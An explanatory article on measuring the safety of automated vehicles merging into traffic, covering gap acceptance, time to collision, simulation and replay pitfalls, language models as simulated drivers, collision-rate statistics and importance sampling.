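# Measuring the safety of automated merging: collision rate, time to collision and gap acceptance

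## What happens in a merge and what can be measured

A vehicle merges when it joins a stream of moving traffic. Drivers merge when they enter a motorway from an on-ramp, enter a roundabout, or reach the end of a lane. An automated vehicle, in which software steers, accelerates and brakes, also has to merge, mostly among human drivers who do not know what it will do next.

Engineers judge the safety of these merges with three kinds of measure. Outcome measures count events, especially collisions. Closeness measures quantify how close two vehicles came to colliding. Gap measures describe which gaps in traffic the vehicle accepted or rejected, and where it positioned itself within the gap it chose.

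A merging vehicle enters the target lane between the leader, which is the vehicle just ahead of it in that lane, and the follower, which is the vehicle just behind. The space between leader and follower is the gap. The merging vehicle divides this gap into the lead gap, from its front bumper to the leader, and the lag gap, from its rear bumper to the follower.

### Joining a motorway from an on-ramp

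An on-ramp usually feeds an acceleration lane, an extra lane that runs beside the motorway for a few hundred metres and then tapers to nothing. It gives drivers room to gain speed and look for a gap. The National Academies' *Design Guidance for Freeway Mainline Ramp Terminals* (2012) reports that, under US design policy, drivers should be within 5 miles per hour (about 2.2 m/s) of the motorway's speed by the time they join it. Drivers often fall short of this, and Polus and colleagues, whose 1985 work the guidance reviews, found average differences from the motorway's speed of 6.5 to 10.2 miles per hour (2.9 to 4.6 m/s) at the end of the acceleration lane.

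Matching speed takes up the early part of the merge. According to the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), a US handbook for road designers, a driver needs about one second to steer from the ramp onto the acceleration lane, and then accelerates until the motorway traffic is in clear view. Comfortable acceleration is at most roughly 2.0 m/s². At that rate, a vehicle that leaves the ramp at 15 m/s needs 5 seconds and 100 m to reach 25 m/s.

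The search for a gap overlaps with this. Human drivers cannot directly measure the speed and distance of a vehicle coming up behind them. Michaels and Fazio (1989), in *Driver Behavior Model of Merging*, proposed that they rely on its angular velocity, which is how fast the angle it makes in their view changes. Angular velocity depends on both the distance and the difference in speed. Michaels and Fazio tested the idea on 102 merges and found that a threshold of angular velocity explained when drivers decided to go. An automated vehicle can estimate distance and speed separately from its sensors, but it still has to predict what the follower will do. If no gap is suitable, the driver or the software changes speed and looks again, perhaps several times.

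The merging vehicle then crosses the line. It briefly occupies part of both lanes, and a vehicle travelling alongside could hit its side. The merge continues after all four wheels are across, because the vehicle may still be slower than the traffic behind it or too close to the vehicle in front. Under rule 259 in the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, drivers in Britain should give priority to traffic already on the motorway, match its speed, and then stay in the left-hand lane long enough to adjust before considering overtaking.

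All of this has to happen before the acceleration lane ends. According to the 2025 guidelines, 85% of entering vehicles merge comfortably within 375 m, a distance that takes 15 seconds to cover at a steady 25 m/s. A driver who has found no gap by then has to abort, which means braking to a stop before the lane ends and starting again from rest beside fast traffic.

The approaching end of the acceleration lane affects which gaps drivers accept. Drivers tend to use the whole lane on well-designed ramps, but the National Academies guidance reports that on poorly designed ones they merge early and aggressively for fear of being trapped at the end. A driver who has waited a long time may also settle for a smaller gap than he or she first wanted, and a driver who decides to force a way in accepts an even smaller gap and accelerates into it. An evaluator who sees an automated vehicle take a tight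 gap needs to know how much lane it had left, because taking that gap 300 m before the end is a different decision from taking it with 20 m to go.

Michaels and Fazio described merging as a joint effort in which drivers on the motorway see the merging vehicle and may slow down or speed up for it. In heavy congestion, drivers can stop searching for gaps and instead take turns at the end of the lane, alternating between the ramp and the motorway. Because other drivers respond, it is harder to tell whether a merge ended well because the merging vehicle chose a good gap or because the vehicle behind it braked.

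### An example merge

The measures are easier to compare on a single case, here a merge onto a motorway at the moment the merging vehicle enters the target lane. All distances are measured from bumper to bumper.

| Vehicle | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 15 m ahead of the merging vehicle | 28 m/s (about 101 km/h) |
| Merging vehicle | 5 m long, between the other two | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
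| Follower | 20 m behind the merging vehicle | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

The lead gap is 15 m and the lag gap is 20 m. The merging vehicle is 5 m long, so the whole gap from leader to follower is 40 m. The leader and follower are both faster than the merging vehicle, so the leader is drawing away and the follower is catching up.

The merging vehicle enters 3 m/s slower than the leader and 5 m/s slower than the follower. This is slower than designers want, but close to what Polus and colleagues observed in real drivers. How much room 40 m provides depends on the speed. People merge into much smaller gaps in slow traffic. In *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* (2021), merging vehicles averaged only about 2.5 m/s, and the mean lead gap in the target lane was about 6 m and the mean lag gap 15 m. At motorway speed, the same distances leave far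 less time to correct a mistake.

### Roundabouts and cut-ins

A roundabout has no acceleration lane. Entering drivers give way to vehicles already going round, which come from the right in Britain (Highway Code, *Roundabouts*) and from the left in the United States. The Texas Department of Transportation's *How to Drive Through a Roundabout* instructs drivers to wait for a safe gap before they enter. They need not stop if there is a gap when they arrive. According to the National Academies guidelines of 2025, drivers' attention goes mostly to judging the gaps in the circulating traffic.

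A roundabout entry has no equivalent of the end of a motorway ramp, so a driver who finds no gap can wait there, although waiting indefinitely delays the passengers and the queue behind. Speeds are also lower. According to the National Academies' *Roundabouts* (2010), a US design guide, this gives drivers more time to react and makes deaths and serious injuries uncommon. However, the driver at the entry has to guess whether a circulating vehicle will leave at the next exit or carry on round, so the gap can turn out larger or smaller than it looked.

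In a cut-in, another vehicle changes lane into the space ahead of the automated vehicle being evaluated, which becomes the follower in a gap it did not choose. This happens when a human driver merges in front of it from an on-ramp, or when an overtaking driver pulls back in too soon, which drivers in Britain should avoid under rule 267 of the Highway Code. An evaluator cannot fault the automated vehicle for the size of the gap, but can judge how early it noticed the other vehicle, how hard it braked, and how quickly it restored a safe distance.

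### What can go wrong

A merge contains two conflicts, or pairs of vehicles whose paths come together. The merging vehicle can run into the leader, for instance if it is still accelerating when the leader brakes. The follower can run into the merging vehicle, typically because the merging vehicle entered too slowly or too close in front. Judging by the speeds in the example merge, the conflict with the follower is the more pressing concern.

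Either conflict can produce a rear-end collision, in which the front of one vehicle strikes the back of another, or a sideswipe, in which two vehicles travelling the same way touch along their sides, usually because one moved across while the other was alongside. The National Academies roundabout guide lists these as the most common crashes where two streams of traffic join. It rates merging conflicts as potentially more severe than conflicts where streams separate, because a side impact is more likely and the side of a vehicle offers less protection than the front or rear.

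Crash records from Washington State show a similar pattern around motorway entrances. For the 2012 design guidance, National Academies researchers examined 7,522 crashes that happened near 525 entrance ramps between 2002 and 2004. Rear-end crashes in the motorway lanes made up 48% of them, and same-direction sideswipes in those lanes another 12%. Only 94 crashes happened on the acceleration lanes. These figures cover all crashes near the ramps, many of which may not have involved anyone merging.

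One group in the Washington data fits neither conflict. Vehicles in the motorway lanes that hit a fixed object but no other vehicle made up 14% of the total, more than the researchers had expected. They suggested that some merging drivers fail to get into the lane and hit a guard rail just beyond its end, and that some drivers already on the motorway swerve to avoid a merging vehicle and leave the road. If the second explanation is right, a merging vehicle can cause a crash without touching anything, and an evaluator who looks only for damage to the automated vehicle would miss it.

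### Why evaluators wanted more than crash counts

The Washington crashes come to fewer than five per entrance ramp per year, across all the traffic that passed. Crashes this rare make it hard to tell whether a change to a ramp or to a vehicle's software has made merging safer.

Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018), in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique*, a manual for roadside observers, describe the problems with using crash counts to measure safety. Crashes are rare, so a reliable estimate takes years, and by then the traffic has usually changed. They are also partly random, so the number at one site varies from year to year even if the site stays the same. Engineers want to know the expected number of crashes, which nobody can observe directly, so even a crash count is an indirect measure of safety. Many crashes are never recorded, and records of the final impact often contain little about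 the behaviour that led up to it. Laureshyn and Várhelyi also object on ethical grounds that people have to get hurt before the method yields an answer.

The last two objections matter a lot for an automated vehicle, because its developers want to find a fault before the vehicle injures anyone and to know what to repair. If the follower in the example merge brakes and avoids a collision, a crash count would record the merge as collision-free, just as it would if the follower had been 200 m back.

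Engineers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities computed from encounters without a collision and used to estimate the risk of one. Laureshyn and Várhelyi require these events to be causally related to crashes or injuries. The review *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* describes such indicators as alternatives or complements to accident records, useful because critical events happen more often than accidents. Developers can also apply them in simulation. In *Criticality Metrics Study for Safety Evaluation of Merge Driving Scenarios*, Imaseki, Sugasawa and colleagues (2024) note that nobody can try every merging situation in real traffic, and propose scoring simulated merges by the effort a vehicle would need to avoid a predicted collision. They checked their measure against video of near misses that human drivers had experienced while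 merging.

Two witnesses can disagree about whether they saw a near miss. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed rating each event on a scale of danger, measured by the time left until the two vehicles would collide. A near miss can then be defined as an encounter without contact in which a stated measure passes a stated threshold. Anyone who applies the same measure and threshold to the same recording should find the same near misses.

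Researchers at General Motors put a method for observing "traffic conflicts" into practice in the late 1960s. In 1977, a workshop in Oslo agreed to define a conflict as an observable situation in which road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding unless one of them changes course or speed. A conflict in this sense is an event at a particular moment, but road designers also use the word for any place where two paths meet, even when no one is there.

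The method is based on a pyramid that Christer Hydén drew in 1987. Ordinary, safe encounters form the broad base, followed by slight conflicts, serious conflicts and, at the narrow top, crashes, with fatal crashes highest. Engineers can estimate the rare events from the common ones if they know how steeply the numbers fall from one level to the next. That condition is hard to meet, and the evidence that near misses correlate with crashes is stronger for some kinds of conflict than for others.

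The pyramid also does not define severity. Two cars can nearly touch in a car park without risk to life, while a fast lorry that passes a cyclist with more room may have come much closer to killing someone. Laureshyn and Várhelyi would ideally define severity as nearness to a serious injury, but they concede that it is not obvious how to estimate the injuries from a crash that did not happen. The Swedish technique is a partial solution, in which observers grade each conflict by the time left before a collision when a road user first brakes or swerves, and by that road user's speed at that moment.

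## Obtaining merges to evaluate: simulation, test tracks and road recordings

To compute any of these measures, an evaluator needs the positions and speeds of the merging vehicle, the leader and the follower over several seconds. The evaluator can simulate the merge, stage it on a test track, or record it on a public road.

In a simulation, an evaluator can repeat one merge thousands of times with a single detail changed, and nobody gets hurt in a collision. Evaluators can also make dangerous situations more common than they are on the road and correct for that afterwards, a method called importance sampling. But the other drivers are software too, so the results depend on how well that software imitates people. Many simulators also simplify the lane change. In *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2020) criticise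 simulators in which a vehicle jumps or drifts between lanes without responding to nearby vehicles, because such a vehicle can never abort a merge.

On a test track, the evaluator can use a real vehicle, with real sensors, brakes and tyres. The surrounding vehicles usually follow a script so that runs are comparable. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues object that laboratory tests with predefined neighbours leave out the interaction between drivers, and scripted track tests have the same problem. A track test can show whether the merging vehicle brakes in time when the leader slows down, but not whether a human follower would have made room. Each run also takes time to set up, so a track yields far fewer merges than a simulation.

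Road recordings show what real drivers do when a vehicle merges in front of them. Researchers film merges from fixed cameras or drones, or scan them with roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Developers also record the traffic around their own vehicles, as Waymo does with cut-ins. However, researchers cannot rerun a recorded merge with one detail changed, and recordings rarely include collisions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) uses 745,540 observations of vehicles following one another on a Chinese expressway, none of which includes a crash. Laughter (2026) uses the same drone recording in *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* and reports that it lasts 5 minutes 33 seconds, so it contains far fewer separate merges than the number of observations suggests.

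A recording of human drivers can still help to test an automated vehicle, if the evaluator inserts the vehicle into the recorded traffic.

### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

In log replay, the evaluator replaces one vehicle in a recording with the automated vehicle and moves all the others exactly as recorded. This works as long as the automated vehicle drives much like the person it replaced, because the other vehicles don't react to anything it does differently.

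Suppose that in the recording behind the example merge, the human driver on the ramp waited and entered behind the follower, which had 40 m of clear road ahead and held 30 m/s. The automated vehicle instead takes the gap ahead of the follower and stays at 25 m/s. The replayed follower keeps its recorded speed, so it closes the 20 m lag gap at 5 m/s and hits the automated vehicle after 4 seconds. On a real road, a driver who took a full second to react and then braked gently, at 2 m/s², would have avoided this collision with almost 9 m to spare.

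In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested four planners (programs that choose a vehicle's path and speed) in 656 episodes built from recorded driving of all kinds, not only merges. Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision. The planner was not at fault in 195 collisions, almost all of which were rear-end collisions where a replayed vehicle ran into the test vehicle. Only 6% followed hard braking by the test vehicle. When the researchers let the other vehicles brake, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Those that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be chance.

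Li and colleagues blamed the planner for a collision unless its vehicle was stationary or was hit from behind by a faster vehicle. This rule needs care in merges, because the planner would also avoid blame if its vehicle pulled out at 25 m/s directly in front of one doing 30 m/s and was hit from behind.

Replay distorts results more the further the automated vehicle departs from the recording. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 2,636 scenarios in which the vehicle departs far enough, for example by merging at a different position, that other road users must respond. Replay produced a collision in 83% of them. They selected scenarios that require a response, so this is not a rate to expect in ordinary testing.

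### How readily a simulated follower yields

Traffic that reacts needs a model of how drivers respond. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a driver's acceleration with a formula:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed they would choose on an empty road, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and Δv the closing speed. The distance the driver wants, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a desired time gap T, a maximum acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. If s is much smaller than s*, the driver brakes hard.

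Plausible settings for the follower in the example merge are v₀ = 33 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². Its desired distance is then about 75 m, but the actual distance is 20 m, so the formula gives a deceleration of about 21 m/s², at least twice what an ordinary car can manage. A simulator with a realistic limit on braking would still make this follower brake immediately and as hard as possible, although gentle braking was enough.

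Such a follower can make a dangerous entry look safe. If the vehicles in the example merge kept their speeds but the merging vehicle entered only 5 m ahead of the follower, a human driver who needs one second to react would hit it before starting to brake. A simulated follower that reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² would close only 1.6 m of that gap and avoid the collision. A follower that always yields to vehicles on the ramp may have slowed to 25 m/s before the merging vehicle crosses the line, and the encounter would look calm.

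IDM traffic can also react too late. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuPlan-R* that an IDM driver responds only to the vehicle ahead, so it ignores a vehicle moving in from the side until that vehicle counts as being in front. In their tests, the vehicle under test had a collision rate of 2.33% among IDM drivers and 1.45% among drivers whose behaviour a neural network had learned from recordings. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), a review, finds that most studies of ramps and junctions still use the model as background traffic, often without calibrating and validating it for close interactions.

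Learned driver models are an improvement on replay, but matching recorded driving more closely doesn't always make a model react better. Zhang and colleagues counted the surrounding vehicles that hit the automated vehicle through their own fault. The average per scenario was 0.98 with replay, 0.14 with the best learned model and 0.62 with the worst. One model, CATK, matched recorded driving more closely than its predecessor, SMART, but did slightly worse when the automated vehicle left the recorded path.

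The simulated drivers' temperament also affects the collision rate. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that, in scenes with dense interactions, the vehicle under test collided in 3.8% of cases with the default simulated drivers, 2.1% with the most conservative and 15.6% with the most aggressive. A collision rate from simulation is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the other drivers.

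Following vehicles that sometimes refuse to yield are useful in tests because they expose planners that rely on other vehicles yielding, a fault that would go unnoticed if they always did. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a vehicle merges from an on-ramp in front of an approaching vehicle that may or may not make room. Three planners that overestimated the approaching vehicle's cooperation collided in 15 to 25% of 20 runs.

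### Language models as simulated drivers

General-purpose language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might be able to simulate human drivers without being fitted to traffic data. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, April 2026) tested this by comparing two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with pairs of people who had driven the same merge in a simulator.

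The merge was deliberately simple. Two vehicles approached the point where their roads joined, neither had right of way, and the drivers could accelerate or brake but not steer. The 11 starting conditions varied the vehicles' speeds and the projected headway, which is how far ahead one vehicle would be at the merge point if both kept their speed.

Separate copies of the same model drove the two vehicles. Once a second, each copy received a text description of the vehicles' speeds, positions and recent movements, with instructions to avoid collisions and drive like a human. It returned a decision to go first or yield and a four-second acceleration plan. The simulator executed the first second of each plan, then requested a new one. Each model completed 110 trials with the standard instructions.

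| Measure | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap when the first vehicle reached the merge point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials in which both drivers changed speed substantially | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Like people, o3 and Gemini tended to go first when their projected headway was larger, and they changed speed in distinct steps. But they responded differently to a difference in speed. For a given projected headway, the faster vehicle starts further back, and people in the faster vehicle tended to let the other driver go first. Gemini tended to go first when it was faster, and the speed difference had no clear effect on o3.

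As a simulated follower, o3 would probably make so much room that dangerous merges would look safe, while Gemini would have collisions that people avoid. Gemini's average gap almost exactly matched the human average, but it collided nine times as often as people did. An evaluator who checked only the average gap would have accepted Gemini as a realistic driver.

The instructions also affected each model differently. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the request to drive like a human, Gemini's collision rate fell to 14.55%. When they instead removed the record of recent movements, it rose to 38.18%. Leaving out the previous plan gave o3 a human-like response to speed but disrupted Gemini's control. The researchers conclude that such models are promising but not yet valid stand-ins for human drivers. Their test had no steering and gave the models perfect information, so it provides little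 evidence about a full motorway merge.

### Reacting early or late to a cut-in

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared two designs for how an automated follower should respond when a human driver cuts in. The reactive design responds once the centre of the merging vehicle has crossed the lane line. The predictive design responds from the start of the lane change, and can slow down earlier for a vehicle still on the ramp.

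One simulation used a two-lane motorway with a 300 m acceleration lane. Either 250 or 750 vehicles an hour joined from the ramp, and up to 90% of the vehicles on the motorway were automated. Each scenario lasted 30 minutes and ran ten times. Merging drivers could abort halfway and return to the acceleration lane if the vehicle behind would have had to brake too hard.

With the busier ramp, and with half the motorway vehicles automated, drivers aborted about 30 merges when the automated vehicles were reactive and fewer than one on average when they were predictive. Risk, measured by combining the probability and energy of a possible crash, peaked about halfway through the lane change in front of a reactive vehicle but stayed low throughout in front of a predictive one.

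A conflict here means that less than 0.5 seconds passed between one vehicle leaving a point on the road and another reaching it. In the main simulations, conflicts became more frequent as the share of automated vehicles grew under both the reactive and predictive designs, but the increase was smaller under the predictive one. The difference between the designs was much larger in a check that gave all vehicles the same basic rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes. In that check, with the busier ramp, the reactive design led to about 411 conflicts and the predictive design to about 6.

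Reacting early performed better in both versions, but how much better depends heavily on the modelling. The simulated predictive vehicle also detected every lane change within 200 m as soon as it began. A real vehicle would miss some lane changes and brake for some that never happened.

### Deciding what counts as a merge

Whatever the source, the evaluator gets a table of positions and speeds, with several rows per second, and has to decide which rows belong to a merge. A study of how vehicles search for gaps should start when the vehicle reaches the acceleration lane, while a study of how close vehicles come to each other can start later, at the first sideways movement towards the target lane.

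The moment of entry needs an exact definition, because two evaluators could otherwise measure the same merge correctly and report different gaps. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues measured conflicts from the place where the merging vehicle's nearest corner crosses the line, but their reactive vehicles responded only once its centre crossed. If a vehicle 1.8 m wide moves sideways at 1 m/s, these two moments are 0.9 seconds apart. In the example merge, the lag gap shrinks from 20 m to 15.5 m in that time, and the lead gap grows from 15 m to 17.7 m.

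When the evaluation ends matters just as much. At the same sideways speed, the whole vehicle has crossed the lane line after 1.8 seconds. An evaluator who stops there would miss the collision in the replayed example, which happens 4 seconds after entry. It is safer to continue until the vehicles have matched speeds or the distances between them have stopped shrinking.

Some measures depend on another moment, the start of evasive action such as braking or swerving. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) warns that researchers define this moment in different ways, which adds error to estimates of the time left before a collision.

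The evaluator also has to decide which attempts to include. Mohammad and colleagues left collisions and unfinished trials out of their comparison of gaps, so Gemini's average of 3.84 m covers only 82 of its 110 trials. Excluding them is reasonable for studying gaps, as long as the collision rate is reported with the average. A table of completed merges would similarly omit all aborted ones. In the Delft check with identical driving rules, drivers aborted 149 merges in front of reactive vehicles at the busier ramp.

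### Errors in position and speed

Every recording contains measurement error. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) reviews its sources. Cameras estimate depth from a flat image, wind moves drones, and heavy rain, fog and snow scatter lidar pulses. Tracking software can also lose a vehicle or confuse it with another. This tends to happen where two drivers are negotiating who goes first, so the data can be least accurate for the interactions the evaluator most needs to measure.

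Misidentifying a vehicle does more harm than a small error in its position, because if the wrong vehicle is recorded as the leader, the lead gap is meaningless however accurate the positions are. Laughter used the raw version of NGSIM, a popular set of US motorway recordings from fixed cameras, and found invalid identifiers for the vehicle ahead and physically unreasonable spacings.

Speed errors often come from position errors, because software calculates speed from the change in position between frames. If a vehicle's measured positions in two frames 0.2 seconds apart are wrong by 5 cm in opposite directions, its calculated speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s.

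An error in the measured closing speed affects time to collision, which is the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed, most when they are closing slowly. Suppose later in the example merge the follower has braked and is 6 m behind the merging vehicle, closing at 1 m/s. The true time to collision is 6 seconds, but measuring the closing speed 0.5 m/s too high gives 4 seconds, and measuring it 0.5 m/s too low gives 12. At the moment of entry, when the vehicles are 20 m apart and closing at 5 m/s, the same error changes the time to collision only from 4 seconds to about 3.6 or 4.4. If the true closing speed were 0.4 m/s, the error could make the follower appear to be falling back, and time to collision would be undefined.

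Measures based on when vehicles pass a point are less sensitive to position error. At 30 m/s, an error of half a metre changes the measured passing time by less than 0.02 seconds. However, a fixed detector measures time to collision poorly, because the leader may have changed speed by the time the follower arrives. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) compared detector estimates with values taken at a single instant and found that the detector estimates tended to understate the danger.

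Errors can also lead to counting collisions that never happened. Laughter trained a model to predict vehicles' paths through a merging area and counted a collision whenever two vehicles came within 2 m of each other. For predictions one second ahead, the average position error was 0.87 m and the collision rate was 95%. Laughter dismisses similar rates for the NGSIM data, where position errors exceeded 17 m, but treats the safety results from this more accurate test as usable. The 95% rate is hard to believe in free-flowing traffic and more likely results from the position errors and the 2 m rule than from danger on the road.

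Filtering reduces these errors by smoothing the positions and speeds over time. Salah and colleagues consider it essential, since noise can look like a conflict or conceal a real one. Too much smoothing can flatten real hard braking, though, so an evaluator should compare results before and after filtering. An evaluator can also recalculate speeds from the recorded positions and compare them with the stored speeds. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, the two typically differed by 0.052 m/s. This shows that the data are consistent, but both speeds could still be wrong if they come from the same faulty positions.

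## Counting collisions

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by a measure of exposure, such as merges attempted, test runs or miles driven. Evaluators can count collisions and measure exposure in several ways, so the same driving can produce very different rates.

### What counts as a collision

In a simulation, a collision usually means that the outlines of two vehicles overlap. On a public road, a collision is counted only if someone notices the contact and reports it. In the US, a federal order required companies to report any physical contact involving their automated vehicles from 2021 until June 2025, but human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. They also fail to report many of those crashes.

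*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the companies' reports for July 2021 to December 2024. It is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation backed by insurers. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents. They discarded about a quarter, including some that were not crashes, such as a parking gate's arm striking a vehicle. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police.

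The reports include 372 crashes of Waymo taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and 64 of these met the same criterion. Those taxis drove roughly 50 million miles, so the rate is 7.4 crashes per million miles if all the reported crashes count, or 1.3 if only the 64 do.

Minor and severe crashes count equally in a collision rate. If the follower in the example merge never braked, it would hit the merging vehicle at a closing speed of 5 m/s. Two cars of equal mass that moved on together after the impact would each change speed by 2.5 m/s. If the merging vehicle had entered at 10 m/s instead of 25, each would change speed by 10 m/s, and the impact would release 16 times as much energy. Waymo calls this change in speed one of the most important predictors of injury. In the company's published crash data, it was below 1 mile per hour (0.4 m/s) in 41% of collisions, excluding those with pedestrians,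 cyclists and motorcyclists. Evaluators therefore often report separate rates for crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues also counted all crashes, but recorded whether the automated vehicle struck the other road user and whether it was the main contributor to the crash. Across all companies, 53 of the crashes that people would probably have reported were front-to-rear. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 3 of these, but was or may have been the main contributor in 7, so in at least four it may have been the main contributor without striking the other vehicle. A slow merge in front of a fast-moving vehicle can cause the same kind of crash.

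### Merges, runs or miles

For a study of merging, the natural denominator is the number of merges attempted, including aborted ones. Simulation studies often divide by the number of test runs instead, which works if each run contains one merge and lasts long enough for a collision to develop.

Operators of deployed vehicles usually count miles rather than merges, but the number of merging collisions per mile depends on how often a vehicle merges as well as how safely it does so. Suppose an automated vehicle collides once in every 10,000 merges. If it merges every 20 miles, merging causes 5 collisions per million miles. If it merges every 200 miles, the figure is 0.5, although the vehicle is no better at merging.

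Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they mix crashes with crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An automated fleet's rate is normally a rate of crashed vehicles, because the company counts crashes and miles for its own vehicles. Comparing that rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

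### What a clean record can prove

An automated vehicle that completes 1,000 merges without a collision may be very safe or may have been lucky. If every merge has the same independent probability p of ending in a collision, the probability of n merges without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 merges without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is 0.3% per merge. At that rate, a commuter who merged 500 times a year would have a collision about every eight months.

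Human drivers do far better than this. Crashes near motorway entrances in Washington State averaged just under five per ramp per year. If an average ramp carried 5,000 vehicles a day and every crash involved a merge, there would be about 2.6 crashes per million merges. An evaluator would need more than a million merges without a crash to show that an automated vehicle's rate was no higher.

The same formula works for miles. An evaluator needs a million miles without a crash to bound the rate at 3 crashes per million miles, which is close to the US average for crashed vehicles. A single crash raises the requirement to about 1.6 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

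The worst outcomes are the rarest, so their rates take the longest to measure. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no worse. Measuring its rate to within about 20% would require 96 fatal crashes, which would take 4.4 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026 and considers this too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatalities.

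Those miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain, but the total describes the fleet's history better than it describes the newest version.

All these bounds assume that the merges are independent and resemble the ones the vehicle will meet later. A thousand simulated merges based on one five-minute recording share the same road, weather and drivers, so they provide less evidence than a thousand merges from different places. Repeating an identical merge in a simulator with no random variation provides no new evidence. The formula also fails if developers repair the software after each collision and rerun the same merges until no collisions occur, because they have fitted the software to those merges.

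### Comparing four methods on 100 runs

Studies of merging often use a small number of runs. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats a merge as a game between the automated vehicle on the ramp and a driver on the main road, in which each can yield or go. The automated vehicle accelerates slightly and uses the other driver's response to estimate how aggressive that driver is. The paper compares this method with three other game-based methods in 100 simulated tests.

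| Method | Collisions in 100 tests | 95% range for the true rate | Mean time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NE-MPC | 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 4.51 s |
| SE-MPC | 1 | 0.03 to 5.4% | 5.85 s |
| PGame | 6 | 2.2 to 12.6% | 5.45 s |
| New method (EGT) | 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 6.22 s |

The ranges are calculated from the collision counts. They allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so a record with no collisions gives an upper limit of 3.6% here rather than 3%.

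A difference between 0 and 1 collision is no evidence that either method is safer. A method with a true collision rate of 1% would complete 100 independent tests without a collision 37% of the time, and it would need 299 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one. The difference between 0 and 6 is stronger evidence. If two equally safe methods had six collisions between them, one method would have all six about 3% of the time. That is moderate evidence against PGame, but it is weaker after accounting for the new method's comparison with three others. A split as uneven as 1 and 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

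The tests were also very similar. All 100 came from one scenario, in which five main-road vehicles started at fixed positions and a speed of 10 m/s. Only one driver's preferred time gap varied at random. Even 100,000 collision-free tests of this kind would provide little evidence about the safety of merging at 25 m/s or when the leader brakes.

The methods ranked differently by mean time to collision than by number of collisions. NE-MPC had no collisions but the lowest mean, while PGame had the most collisions and a higher mean. An average over many ordinary moments can be high even if a few merges end in collisions.

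### Making rare collisions common

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that dangerous events are so rare that testing by mileage alone would take billions of miles, which is impractical even in simulation. They use importance sampling instead, and have applied it to estimate the crash rate of an open-source driving system.

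The method can be shown with a simplified merge in which the follower either yields or refuses to:

1. The evaluator estimates from recordings how often followers refuse. Suppose it is 1 merge in 1,000.
2. In the test, the evaluator makes the follower refuse in half of all merges.
3. The evaluator gives each merge a weight, which is the true probability of the follower's behaviour divided by its probability in the test. A merge with a refusal gets 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a merge in which the follower yields gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.
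4. The evaluator adds up the weights of the merges that ended in a collision and divides by the total number of merges.

Suppose the automated vehicle collides in 20% of merges when the follower refuses and never when the follower yields. Followers refuse in 0.001 of ordinary merges, so the true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. In 1,000 ordinary merges, the evaluator would most likely see no collisions. In 1,000 merges under the altered test, about 500 followers refuse and about 100 collisions occur. Weighting each collision by 0.002 gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 9.5% of the rate, and ordinary testing would need about 555,000 merges to reach the same precision.

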